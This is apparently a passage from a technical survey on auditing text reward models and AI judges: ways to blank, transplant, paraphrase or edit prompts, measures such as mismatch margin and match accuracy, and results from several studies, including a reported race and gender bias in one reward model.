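Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, tested for a more serious case. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a person is black or white, or female or male, and selected those where the difference shouldn't affect the answer. A language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt. Demir and colleagues kept only the responses that fit both versions of the prompt without any change to demographic words. They then scored each response under both versions with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which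 had the highest pair accuracy in Zhou and Li's benchmark.

Identical responses scored higher under the white prompt in 69.0 percent of comparisons and under the male prompt in 73.8 percent. The table shows the average advantage of the white or male prompt, in the reward model's units.

| | All responses | Responses written for the white or male prompt | Responses written for the black or female prompt |
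|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.243 | 0.331 | 0.153 |
| Gender | 0.236 | 0.379 | 0.088 |

Demir and colleagues split each advantage into two parts. For race, the average of 0.331 and 0.153 is about 0.24, which is a constant preference for the white prompt. Half the difference between them is about 0.09, which is the bonus a response gets under the prompt it was written for. For gender, the constant preference is also about 0.24, and the bonus is about 0.15.

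The constant is a prompt-only term, so it matters only when responses to different prompts are compared. A filter that pools them would keep more of the responses to white and male users. The bonus belongs to the prompt-dependent part, so it doesn't cancel when two responses to the same prompt are compared. When the prompt says "male", the bonus raises the score of a response written for the male prompt by about 0.29 relative to one written for the female prompt. If the two would otherwise tie, the Bradley–Terry probability of preferring the response written for the male prompt rises from 50 to 57 percent.

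The effect is small and comes from a single reward model, but reinforcement learning can amplify it. Demir and colleagues fine-tuned a model only on prompts without demographic information, then trained it against these rewards. Its responses became more helpful, but its yes-or-no decisions differed more between demographic groups. Training that also compared the responses to both versions under the same prompt reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

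Removing all demographic information from the reward model's input would cause other errors. Of the 2,582 prompt pairs in the full dataset, Demir and colleagues classify 1,737 as requiring the same answer, such as requests for cooking instructions. Another 379 require different answers, such as requests for notable female filmmakers instead of male ones. Demir and colleagues accept either a changed or an unchanged answer for the remaining 466, which include requests for advice before a blind date. A language model assigned these labels under a policy written with domain experts, and Demir and colleagues acknowledge that the choices behind the labels are open to dispute.

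## How are inputs removed, replaced or scrambled, and what does each change test?

Demir and colleagues changed only a person's race or gender in a prompt and kept the response the same. Auditors can alter a scorer's input in many other ways, and each tests something different. The table applies the main ones to the prompt "What is the surface area of a cube with side 4?" and the response "96". Only the prompt changes in every row except the first and last.

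| Operation | What the scorer receives | What else stays the same | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on partial input | Responses only, in training and testing | Labels and model design | Whether responses alone predict the label |
| Empty prompt | "96" with no prompt | Nothing | Whether the score depends on having a prompt |
| Generic instruction | "Please respond." | Input format | Whether the score depends on this particular request |
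| Random transplant | "Suggest three names for a cat." | Use of a real prompt | Whether the scorer detects an unrelated response |
| Near transplant | "How do I find the area of a cube's face?" | Approximate topic | Whether it detects a less obvious mismatch |
| Length-matched transplant | An unrelated prompt of similar length | Prompt length | Whether length explains the effect of a transplant |
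| Related task | "What is the volume of a cube with side 4?" | Topic and most details | Whether the scorer checks what the user asked for |
| Paraphrase | "A cube has sides of 4. Find its surface area." | Meaning | How much wording alone changes the score |
| Scrambled word order | "side the cube 4 of what area a with surface is" | Words and length | Whether word order matters |
| Changed numbers | "What is the surface area of a cube with side 5?" | Everything but the number | Whether the scorer checks the details |
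| Fixed reply | The real prompt with a stock reply | The real prompt | How much the score depends on the prompt alone |

### Choosing the replacement

An empty prompt is the simplest change. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models for math this way, deleting the question and keeping the solution. This also changes the format, since these models normally receive a question before the solution. A generic instruction keeps the format. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used "Please respond." and "Write something." as well as an empty prompt. But these instructions still have a meaning that can affect the score. "96" is an odd response to "Write something.", so its score could fall because the scorer correctly judged it against the new instruction.

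For random transplants, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski pair each response with four random prompts from other examples. This is an easy test because a scorer can reject "96" as a response to a request for a list of cat names without doing any arithmetic. Their near transplants use the four prompts in the dataset most similar to the original, measured by shared words or by sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. Their length-matched transplants use random prompts whose word count is within 10 percent of the original's.

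Xu and colleagues' "question shuffling" test is a random transplant, because it reassigns whole questions to other solutions. Scrambling the words within a question is a different test. A stable score on it is hard to interpret, because the scorer might only be matching words such as "cube" and "surface", or it might have reconstructed the original question.

Paraphrases are the control for the other changes. If rewording a prompt changes the score as much as replacing it with a related task, the score change from the replacement is weak evidence that the scorer responded to the new task. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used the language model Qwen3-8B to write three paraphrases and three related tasks for each prompt. For 50 of the 519 prompts, the model failed to produce valid paraphrases in two attempts. Those prompts had a median length of 113 words, compared with 40 for the rest, so the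 control covers long prompts less well.

Changing a number in the question can reverse the correct verdict. If a cube's side changes from 4 to 5, its surface area changes from 96 to 150, so the answer "96" becomes wrong. Xu and colleagues used random numbers, which usually make every available solution wrong. The scores should then fall, but the auditor no longer has a correct ranking to check. An auditor can keep a correct ranking by choosing a number that makes one of the other responses correct.

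The fixed reply keeps the response constant while the prompt varies. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used "Thank you for your question. I will do my best to help." This reply also helps check the transplants, because if it scores higher under the original prompts than under their replacements, the replacements may get lower scores in general. Two of the seven reward models they checked showed this difference with the related tasks, but none did with random transplants.

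The same operations work for other inputs. *VisionQ* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies AI judges that compare images on a named criterion, such as sharpness. It replaces the criterion with a generic question, "Which output is better overall?", and the images with white tiles or with images from another question.

### The problem of unfamiliar inputs

The main technical objection to removing an input is that a model that was not trained on incomplete inputs may react to their strangeness rather than to the missing information. For this reason, Elazar and colleagues swapped sentences instead of deleting them.

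Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* how large this effect can be in image classification. When they replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in each photograph with an average color value, a trained network's accuracy fell from 76.68 percent to 0.5 percent. New networks that they trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53 percent. The remaining pixels therefore contained most of the information needed, and most of the original network's drop in accuracy came from the unfamiliar input.

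RemOve And Retrain (ROAR) tests techniques meant to identify which pixels matter to a model. For each technique, ROAR deletes the pixels ranked highest from both training and test images, trains new networks and measures the loss of accuracy. It repeats the training five times because the results vary slightly. ROAR was also tried on artificial data in which only 4 of 16 features were informative. When the useless features were deleted first, accuracy still fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held steady until only the informative features were left to delete.

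Retraining produces a different network from the one under audit. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the deleted pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the same information may be available elsewhere in the input. For a reward model, deleting every prompt and retraining produces the response-only baseline, which is also a different model from the one under audit.

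Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that if an auditor replaces part of the input to one fixed model and the prediction changes, the replacement unambiguously caused the change. Training on such inputs would produce a different model.

They still see a problem with how people interpret the result. Suppose a model learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and an auditor replaces the word with a blank symbol that never appeared in the training data. The model's answer then depends largely on chance factors such as its random starting weights. People expect the test to show what the model learned from the data, but it partly measures those chance factors. Similarly, if a reward falls when the prompt is blank, the reward depends on having a prompt, but the drop doesn't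 show that the model compares the response with the request.

The method of removal also affects how much accuracy a model loses. Hase and colleagues removed random tokens (words or parts of words) from the inputs of text classifiers in five ways. Models generally lost the least accuracy when the researchers replaced the tokens with a blank symbol or hid them from the model's attention mechanism. Setting the tokens' internal representations to zero lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using the blank symbol, even though both methods removed the same tokens.

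One approach is to train the model on reduced inputs from the start. Each training batch includes a second copy of every example, with most of the tokens removed and the label unchanged. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy on full inputs by an average of 0.7 points and raised accuracy on reduced inputs by up to 22.9 points. The audit can then test the same model that is in use. However, only a developer can do this, and it could be risky for a reward model. Copies without prompts would train it to predict preferences from the responses alone, which may encourage the habit the audit is meant to detect.

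### Permuting inputs across examples

Transplants avoid blank inputs. Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, turned them into a measure of how much a trained model relies on one of its inputs, such as the image in visual question answering:

perceptual score = (accuracy with the real input − average accuracy with inputs from other examples) / Z

This test swaps the input five times for each test example, without retraining the model. The score is near zero if swapping makes no difference, and negative if the model is less accurate with the real input than with a random one.

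Z puts the difference on a common scale, and there are two versions. One divides by the most that a model could gain over always choosing the most common answer. The other divides by the model's own accuracy. The choice can change which model appears to use the image more, as in these results on VQA v2, in percent:

| Model | Real image | Swapped image | Score relative to possible gain | Score relative to own accuracy |
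|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 69.0 | 36.5 | 47.4 | 47.2 |
| LMH | 54.3 | 27.9 | 38.5 | 48.6 |

LXMERT loses more points than LMH when the image changes, but LMH loses a slightly larger share of its accuracy. Gat and colleagues recommend using both versions of the score, the first dividing the drop in accuracy by the possible gain over guessing and the second dividing it by the original accuracy. For response pairs, the possible gain over guessing is 50 points. If a scorer falls from 90 to 70 percent when its prompts change, it therefore scores 0.4 (20/50) by the first version and 0.22 (20/90) by the second.

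Hu, Li and Zhou point out in *SHAPE* (2022) that the average can hide opposite effects. An input from an example with the same label may support the original answer, while one from an example with a different label may count against it. Suppose half the prompts in the snow pairs ask for an inversion and half for a negation. A scorer that follows every prompt will keep its verdict after half of the random swaps and reverse it after the other half, so it agrees with the original labels 50 percent of the time. A scorer that guesses whenever the prompt comes from another example also gets 50 percent. To tell the two scorers apart, an auditor has to report same-label and different-label swaps separately, as Hu and colleagues recommend.

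They also propose a measure of how much a model gains from using two inputs together:

accuracy with both − accuracy with only the first − accuracy with only the second + accuracy with neither

In the exclusive-or example, this is 100 − 50 − 50 + 50, or 50 points. When response pairs are in random order, accuracy is 50 percent both with only the prompt and with neither input. Those two terms cancel, leaving full-input accuracy minus response-only accuracy.

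Permutation can still create unfamiliar inputs. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019; a different Hooker) gives the example of a medical model that uses gender and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status makes the model score pregnant men as often as pregnant women. In a simulation with ten features, two of them strongly correlated, permutation tests on random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above three other features with the same true effect. This happened because shuffling one of the pair created combinations absent from the training data. A random transplant could similarly exaggerate how much a reward model uses the prompt.

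Auditors can retrain the model without a feature or choose replacements that fit the rest of the example. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, develop the second approach for numerical data. One of their methods predicts a feature from the others and shuffles only the prediction errors, after a transformation that keeps the new values within the range of the data.

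Near transplants are a rough equivalent for text, but the more plausible the new prompt is, the more likely the response is to answer it well, in which case the score shouldn't fall. If a response reveals its prompt completely, the only prompts that fit it are the original and its paraphrases, and the test can't detect whether the scorer uses the prompt.

### Measures and their chance levels

Xu and colleagues summarize their results with absolute score change, rank correlation and the accuracy of best-of-n selection, while Modrzejewski and Radzikowski use the mismatch margin and what the table calls match accuracy.

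| Measure | Calculation | Result if the scorer ignores the prompt | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute score change | Average size of the change in score, ignoring its direction | 0 | None |
| Rank correlation | Agreement between the rankings of the same responses before and after the change | 1 | 0 |
| Pair accuracy | Share of pairs that the scorer orders as the label does | Depends on the data | 50 percent |
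| Mismatch margin | Average fall in score under wrong prompts, in standard deviations of the original scores | 0 | 0 |
| Match accuracy | Share of responses that score higher under their own prompt than under every wrong one | Always a tie | 20 percent with four wrong prompts, 25 percent with three |
| Share of selection gain lost | Loss in best-of-n accuracy, divided by the original gain over picking at random | 0 | 100 percent |

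Absolute score change is the hardest to interpret because it depends on the scorer's scale and includes changes in the prompt-only term. Rank correlation is unaffected by those changes, but it gives a swap between two nearly identical responses the same weight as a swap between a good response and a bad one.

Suppose a response scores 3 under its own prompt and 1, 0, 0 and −1 under four wrong prompts. The four wrong-prompt scores average 0. If the original scores have a standard deviation of 2, the mismatch margin for this response is (3 − 0)/2 = 1.5. The response also counts toward match accuracy, because 3 is higher than all four wrong-prompt scores.

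A large margin doesn't show that a scorer can pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. A scorer that only checks the topic would give both "96" and the surface-area formula lower scores under a prompt about cats, so it could have a large margin and still prefer the formula when the user asks for a number.

The share of selection gain lost measures how much changing the input worsens best-of-n selection. Suppose picking one of n responses at random gives 60 percent correct answers, and best-of-n selection gives 70 percent with the real prompts and 67 percent with blank ones. Removing the prompts then loses 3 of the 10 points gained, or 30 percent. The share can exceed 100 percent if the altered scores select worse than chance, and it becomes unreliable when the original gain is small.

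### An example with 1,000 pairs

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 response pairs. In 700 of them, one response is better under nearly any prompt. In the other 300, which response is better depends on the prompt. An auditor compares a response-only scorer with one that receives the full input.

| Pairs | Response-only scorer | Full-input scorer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 where the prompt hardly matters | 665 correct (95%) | 665 correct (95%) | 0 points |
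| 300 where the prompt decides | 150 correct (50%) | 240 correct (80%) | 30 points |
| All 1,000 | 815 correct (81.5%) | 905 correct (90.5%) | 9 points |

The two scorers differ by 30 points on pairs where the better response depends on the prompt. These pairs are 30 percent of the total, so the overall gap is 9 points. If only 100 of the 1,000 pairs depended on the prompt, the overall gap would be 3 points.

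The overall gap can also come from the easier pairs. A full-input scorer that got all 700 of them right would reach the same 90.5 percent with only 68 percent accuracy on the pairs that depend on the prompt.

To find the 300 pairs where the prompt matters, the auditor can check whether a sensible change to the prompt would reverse the correct order. This works better than taking the pairs that the response-only scorer gets wrong. The scorer makes 185 errors, but 35 are on pairs where the prompt hardly matters, and it gets 150 of the 300 right by luck.

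Suppose the full-input scorer falls from 90.5 to 75 percent when the auditor blanks the prompts. The response-only scorer reaches 81.5 percent without them, so lost information need not account for more than 9 of the 15.5 points lost. The other 6.5 points reflect how the full-input scorer handles a blank prompt, including any effect of the blank being unusual input.

### A minimal audit

The following procedure combines these tests for a scorer of response pairs. For a judge with a rubric, source or image, the auditor would repeat steps 3 and 5 for each input.

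1. Fix the scorer's version, settings and input format, then score the original data. Check the accuracy against published results where they exist, and make sure that the whole prompt and response reach the scorer.
2. Train a response-only model on comparable data, or run an AI judge without the prompt.
3. Score the same responses under a generic instruction, several random prompts and several similar ones. Use paraphrases as a control.
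4. Score a fixed reply under both the original and the replacement prompts.
5. Edit some prompts so that the other response becomes the right one, and count how often the scorer reverses its verdict.
6. Compare each condition with the original on the same pairs, both overall and where the prompt decides.

Step 1 matters because small differences in format can have large effects. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed the end-of-text marker, the mismatch margin fell by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations for four of the five main models that use the marker. Missing context can also make a judge look worse than it is. Vu and colleagues found that their standard test had cut short 126 of its 309 questions and left out the reference images, so they ran a separate test with the full questions and images.

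Step 5 is the most direct test of whether a scorer follows the prompt. Vu and colleagues propose an equivalent test for rubrics, using comparisons in which two criteria favor different images, but their benchmark doesn't include any. A few hundred edited pairs give a useful estimate. With 300 pairs, an accuracy of 80 percent has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points at 95 percent confidence.

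An audit report should give the exact replacement text, the method for choosing transplants, the number of examples dropped and the results for every condition. It should also give the chance level, which may need calculating. For example, Vu and colleagues mix questions with two, three and four options, so guessing scores 32.2 percent. For a judge that compares options, they also test every rotation of the option order, since reordering can change the verdict.

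Uncertainty estimates need to account for related examples. Vu and colleagues calculate theirs by repeatedly resampling whole source papers, because questions from the same paper may be similar. For response pairs, the auditor would resample prompts, keeping all of each prompt's responses together.

Auditors should also report how they treat unusable answers. Vu and colleagues count them as wrong, while Modrzejewski and Radzikowski drop a prompt from their selection analysis if any of its responses has no usable score. If a judge refuses to answer more often when the prompt is blank, counting refusals as wrong makes the judge appear to rely more on the prompt, while dropping them changes which examples the auditor compares.

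## Do text reward models use the prompt?

Three studies have applied tests of this kind to text reward models. They measure different things, so their conclusions can all be true even though they seem to conflict. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models for mathematics hardly need the question. Mao and colleagues report that a reward model's preference between two responses barely changes when the model receives the wrong prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski find that most reward models almost always score a response higher under its own prompt than under other prompts.

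### Math solutions without their questions

Xu and colleagues tested four reward models that estimate whether a solution to a math problem is correct. One is an outcome reward model and the other three are process reward models. For the process reward models, they used the score of the last step. They scored each solution with its question, without the question, and with a question from another problem. They also removed the first half of the solution, the second half, or everything except the final answer.

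Xu and colleagues first measured the absolute change in scores from one of the process reward models, using 32 solutions per question. Deleting the question changed the scores least. Substituting another problem's question changed them more, and putting random numbers in the original question changed them most, especially on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Deleting the question also changed the ranking of the solutions least. They infer that the models check whether a solution is coherent and complete, and depend much less on the problem statement.

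The two replacement tests are evidence against part of this conclusion. Changing the numbers in a question couldn't affect the scores given by a model that ignored the question, but it would change a careful grader's scores a lot.

Best-of-n selection shows whether these changes affect which solution the reward model picks. The table gives the percentage of selected solutions that were correct, averaged over four math benchmarks, with eight solutions to choose from for each problem.

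| Solutions written by | Reward model | No selection | With the question | Question deleted | Another question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 8B, outcome | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 8B, process | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Skywork 1.5B, process | 64.4 | 66.2 | 66.0 | 65.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Skywork 7B, process | 64.4 | 66.7 | 65.8 | 64.4 |

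In the first row, selection with the question adds 10.4 points. Deleting the question removes 3.0 of those points, or 29 percent of the gain. Replacing it with another problem's question lowers the score by 11.2 points, more than the whole gain. A reward model that ignored the question would have scored 35.2 percent in all three conditions.

The 3.0-point loss from removing the question is about as large as the loss from removing half of the solution. The same reward model lost 3.0 points without the first half and 2.6 without the second. The process reward model in the second row lost 1.9 points without the question, 2.2 without the first half and 3.3 without the second.

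Xu and colleagues argue that deleting the question has little effect, citing a result for the Skywork 1.5B model with 16 solutions per problem, where average accuracy fell only from 66.5 to 66.1 percent. But selection had raised accuracy by only 2.1 points, so this loss is almost a fifth of the gain. The results for Qwen's solutions are also noisy because most of the solutions were correct. With eight solutions per problem, deleting the question raised the Skywork 1.5B model's accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark from 84.6 to 86.4 percent, a difference of nine problems.

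Xu and colleagues are right that these models can often pick a good solution without the question, since solutions usually restate much of the problem. But the models may still use the question when they have it. Replacing the question with a wrong one tests for this, whereas deleting it only tests whether the models can do without it.

Xu and colleagues don't report whether all eight solutions to a problem received the same wrong question, which affects how to interpret the wrong-question results. If they did, the reward model lost its ability to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. If each solution received a different question, some of the decline in performance could come from differences between the questions, because the part of the score that depends only on the prompt cancels out only when solutions share a prompt. The scores depend on the question in both cases, but only the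 first case would show that the ranking of solutions to the same problem also depends on it.

### The same preference under other prompts

Mao and colleagues used QRM-Llama3-8B to score response pairs from two datasets, first under the original prompt and then under randomly chosen prompts from the same dataset. Under the random prompts, the reward gaps between paired responses stayed centered near their original values. The researchers conclude that the gap depends mainly on the responses.

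This is a more relevant test for best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning than the change in a single response's score, because both methods compare responses to the same prompt. However, QRM-Llama3-8B's training data included both datasets. The model may have memorized which response in each pair was preferred, which could keep the gap stable even when the prompt changes. The gap might be less stable for new responses.

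The right gap under a random prompt is also unclear. If the prompt asks for cat names, "96" and the formula for a cube's surface area are both useless. A good scorer could rate them about equally, or still prefer the one with better general quality. Many of the swapped prompts have no right answer to check the preference against, though Mao and colleagues consider them meaningful queries. A stable gap is clearly a mistake only if it persists under a prompt for which the other response is better.

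### Scores under the right and wrong prompts

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared the scores that each response received under different prompts. Their main tests used 519 prompts from HelpSteer2, each with two responses, and six open reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The two Skywork models and Tulu learned from pairwise preferences, and the other three from ratings.

The table shows each model's mismatch margin and match accuracy, which is how often a response scores highest with its own prompt. Chance accuracy is 20 percent with the four random prompts and 25 percent with the three related tasks.

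| Reward model | Margin, random prompts | Own prompt wins | Margin, related tasks | Own prompt wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 Qwen3 8B | 3.16 | 99% | 2.16 | 97% |
| Skywork Llama 3.1 8B | 3.60 | 98% | 2.55 | 97% |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | 3.25 | 99% | 2.16 | 96% |
| ArmoRM Llama 3 8B | 3.65 | 99% | 1.90 | 94% |
| DPA Mistral 7B | 3.37 | 94% | 1.77 | 96% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 1.09 | 88% | 1.08 | 96% |

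These models clearly use the prompt. Wrong prompts of about the same length as the original gave nearly the same margins as random ones, so prompt length doesn't explain the result. The test is also easy, since a Skywork model with only 0.6 billion parameters scored 99 percent with random prompts.

The models detect more than a change of subject, since they still score a response higher under its original prompt than under a related task at least 94 percent of the time. Paraphrases changed the scores by an average of 0.12 to 0.23 standard deviations, far less than the related tasks did. However, DPA and Skywork Llama also scored a stock reply lower under the related tasks, so part of their margins on those tasks doesn't depend on the response.

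The margins were even smaller, between 0.70 and 1.29, when the wrong prompt was a sub-question of the original. Responses scored higher with the original prompt 69 to 79 percent of the time. A smaller penalty makes sense because a response to the full question usually also answers part of the sub-question.

Earlier messages in a conversation also affect the score. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took 163 multi-turn conversations and kept only the user's last message before the response. Across 17 scorers, including three general language models used as judges, this changed the response's score by an average of 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations.

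Leaving out the end-of-text marker can hide nearly all of a reward model's dependence on the prompt. Without the marker, the margin for random prompts fell from 3.16 to 0.51 for Skywork V2, from 3.25 to 0.28 for URM, and from 3.65 to 0.68 for ArmoRM. An auditor who left it out could wrongly conclude that URM almost ignores the prompt.

### Differences between prompts

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also measured how much of the variation in scores lies between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. On HelpSteer2, the share between prompts was 34 to 64 percent for the six reward models and about zero for human ratings. On the older HelpSteer dataset, it was 45 to 65 percent for 18 scorers and 26 percent for human ratings. The models therefore tended, more than people, to give higher scores to responses to some prompts than to others.

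The human figures aren't entirely comparable. In HelpSteer, annotators rated each response independently, while in HelpSteer2 they rated the responses to a prompt in sequence. Rating in sequence may have encouraged them to compare the responses, which would leave less variation between prompts. The two datasets also used different annotators and sources of responses.

A high share doesn't show that a model uses the prompt. When one generic instruction replaced every prompt in HelpSteer2, the share was still 44 to 59 percent, even though the remaining differences could only come from the responses. Responses written for the same original prompt tend to resemble each other. For example, all the responses to a programming request may contain code.

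The generic instruction did make the differences between prompts' average scores less accurate. In HelpSteer, the correlation between a prompt's average score and its average human rating was 0.40 to 0.58 for the six models with the real prompts, and −0.03 to 0.15 with the generic instruction. The models therefore needed the prompt to predict which prompts had received good responses.

This ability is separate from ranking responses to one prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained three versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer ratings. All three learned how ratings differ between responses to the same prompt. One also learned the correct average rating for each prompt, another learned the averages of other prompts, and the third learned no averages.

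The version without averages was best at ordering responses to the same prompt, with 76.1 percent pair accuracy against 75.3 percent for the version with correct averages. But when each version selected the top 30 percent of responses from a pool of many prompts, the version with correct averages chose responses that people had rated 0.118 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4. A developer who chose by pair accuracy would have picked the worse version for filtering data.

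The training method also affects the mismatch margin. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on the same HelpSteer2 pairs, some to predict ratings and some with the Bradley–Terry loss. The average margin was 2.75 for the rating models and 2.00 for the Bradley–Terry models, although their pair accuracy was nearly the same, at 74 and 75 percent. Part of the difference arises because the margin is divided by the standard deviation of the scores, and the Bradley–Terry models' scores varied more between prompts. Dividing by only the within-prompt standard deviation gives margins of about 3.4 and 2.9.

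This supports Mao and colleagues' argument that pairwise training doesn't require a model to use the prompt, and that pair accuracy won't show whether it does. Even so, the Bradley–Terry models scored a response highest with its own prompt 95 percent of the time. They had learned to detect mismatches without training examples that paired a response with the wrong prompt.

### Detecting a mismatch and ranking by the prompt

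A scorer that only checks the topic can combine a large mismatch margin with a ranking that never changes. Suppose its reward is

r(x, y) = g(y) + b × t(x, y)

Here g(y) is a score for the response alone, t(x, y) is 1 if the response is on the prompt's topic and 0 otherwise, and b is a bonus for being on topic. Let g be 1 for "96" and 2 for the surface-area formula, and let b be 5.

| The prompt asks for | "96" | Formula | Gap |
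|---|---|---|---|
| The surface area as a number | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| The method for calculating it | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Names for a cat | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Each response scores 5 points lower under the prompt about cats, but the gap between them is still 1. Mao and colleagues report this pattern.

Real reward models seem to give a bonus of this kind. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fitted a statistical model to the scores responses received with their own prompts, wrong prompts and a generic instruction. The match between a response and its own prompt had the largest effect, 4 to 18 times that of the response itself. If all the responses to a prompt receive a similar bonus, it cancels out when their scores are compared.

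We can use another of their measurements to see how much of the ranking remains when the prompt is wrong. For responses to the same prompt, they estimated how many standard deviations a reward model's score rises for each standard deviation increase in the human rating. The table gives these slopes for HelpSteer, along with each model's accuracy on the part of RewardBench 2 built around off-topic responses.

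| Reward model | Slope, own prompt | Slope, random prompts | Accuracy with off-topic responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 Qwen3 8B | 0.39 | −0.15 | 96% |
| Skywork Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34 | −0.22 | 94% |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | −0.17 | 97% |
| ArmoRM Llama 3 8B | 0.54 | 0.19 | 73% |
| DPA Mistral 7B | 0.54 | 0.26 | 75% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.34 | 0.13 | 51% |

The scorer in the cube example would give better responses the same advantage under any unrelated prompt, but none of these models did. ArmoRM, DPA and Tulu kept a third to a half of their original slope. For the other three, the slope became negative, so responses that people had rated higher tended to score lower under a random prompt. This is probably because a good response is specific to its own prompt and conflicts more obviously with a different one, while a vague response fits many prompts.

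The three models whose slopes became negative also scored highest on the benchmark with off-topic responses. The mismatch margin didn't separate those three from the other three. ArmoRM had the largest margin but scored only 73 percent on that benchmark. With six models this could be a coincidence, but it makes sense because the benchmark requires a model to compare different responses to one prompt, whereas the margin compares scores for one response under different prompts.

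The results also depend on the responses. On HelpSteer2, all six models' slopes stayed positive under random prompts, between 0.06 and 0.23. Tulu's slope fell only from 0.30 to 0.23, while Skywork Llama's fell from 0.46 to 0.06. Mao and colleagues' finding of a stable preference therefore roughly describes Tulu on HelpSteer2, but not Skywork Llama on HelpSteer2 or any of the six models on HelpSteer. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski didn't test QRM-Llama3-8B.

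The math results suggest that the reward models do more than check whether a solution is on topic. If all the solutions to a problem were paired with the same unrelated question, a scorer like the one in the cube example would take the same bonus away from each, so it would still pick the same solution and selection would keep its full gain. In Xu and colleagues' results for the two Llama reward models, the gain disappeared. But if the solutions were paired with different questions, chance differences in how well each question matched its solution could also have removed the gain.

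### Four responses that each fit a different prompt

A better test of ranking uses prompts that reverse the correct order of on-topic responses. In Zhou and Li's benchmark, RMGAP, each task has four responses, and each response is the best answer to a different prompt.

The four responses to each task differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Each of these five aspects of style has five levels, and any two responses must differ by at least eight levels in total. A language model then reads all four responses and writes a realistic request for each, without naming the style directly. Two other models check the results, and a third settles disagreements. Zhou and Li also inspected a random 20 percent of the items by hand.

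Every request has two paraphrases, so an item contains 12 prompts. A reward model gets a pair or a best-of-four choice right only if the intended response scores strictly higher than every alternative. A scorer that ignores the prompt therefore gets 50 percent of pairs and 25 percent of best-of-four choices right, provided it never gives two responses the same score.

Ties count as errors, so a scorer that gives every response the same score gets zero on both measures. This affects language models that grade each response from 1 to 10. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for example, got only 30.0 percent of pairs right, probably because it gave many responses the same grade. Accuracy below 50 percent therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model prefers the wrong response.

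Four of Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's six reward models also appear in Zhou and Li's results, although the Skywork Llama model may be a different version.

| Reward model | Own prompt beats four random prompts | Pairs in RMGAP | Best of four in RMGAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 Qwen3 8B | 99% | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | 99% | 67.3% | 45.3% |
| Skywork Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 64.7% | 42.1% |
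| Tulu 3 8B | 88% | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| A scorer that ignores the prompt | 20% | 50% | 25% |

(The 20 percent in the last row assumes that the auditor breaks ties at random.)

The first three models almost always recognize a response's own prompt among random ones, but are much less reliable at choosing between on-topic responses. They still do clearly better than a scorer that ignores the prompt.

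We can estimate how often a model changes its preference when it should. For any two responses, one set of prompts favors the first and another favors the second. A model can be right in both cases, in one, or in neither. A model that never changes its preference is always right in exactly one. If a is its pair accuracy, then

share right in both − share right in neither = 2a − 1

For Skywork V2, a is 0.70, so the difference is 40 percentage points. The model therefore reversed its preference correctly in at least 40 percent of cases. It did so in at most 70 percent, because the share of cases where it is right both times can't exceed its overall accuracy. For Tulu, the range is about 25 to 63 percent.

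RMGAP's paraphrase test measures how often a reward model ranks responses the same way under all three wordings of a request. A scorer that ignores the prompt would do so 100 percent of the time, and random rankings would agree once in 576 times. The highest rate among the 24 models was 60.4 percent, so every model's rankings depended on the prompt in some way, including on changes of wording that should have made no difference.

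RM-Mistral-7B got 50.0 percent of pairs and 25.2 percent of best-of-four choices right, almost exactly what a scorer would get by ignoring the prompt. But its rankings often changed with the prompt's wording, so the prompt affected its rankings without making it better at picking the response that fit the request.

A model could score higher on consistency just by using the prompt less. Tulu was among the most consistent models, at 60.4 percent, compared with 58.0 percent for Skywork V2, which was more accurate. Qwen3-235B, a language model that ranked all four responses at once, got 69.8 percent of pairs right, about as many as Skywork V2, but gave the same ranking for all three wordings only 16.3 percent of the time.

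RMGAP's prompts differ in the style of answer they call for, so its results may not apply to prompts that differ in content, such as one asking for an area and one asking how to calculate it. A scorer might also do well by matching the style of the response to the style of the prompt, which uses the prompt but doesn't require understanding the request. In the armed robbery example, the request for a legal definition is formal, while the one about teenagers is long and conversational.

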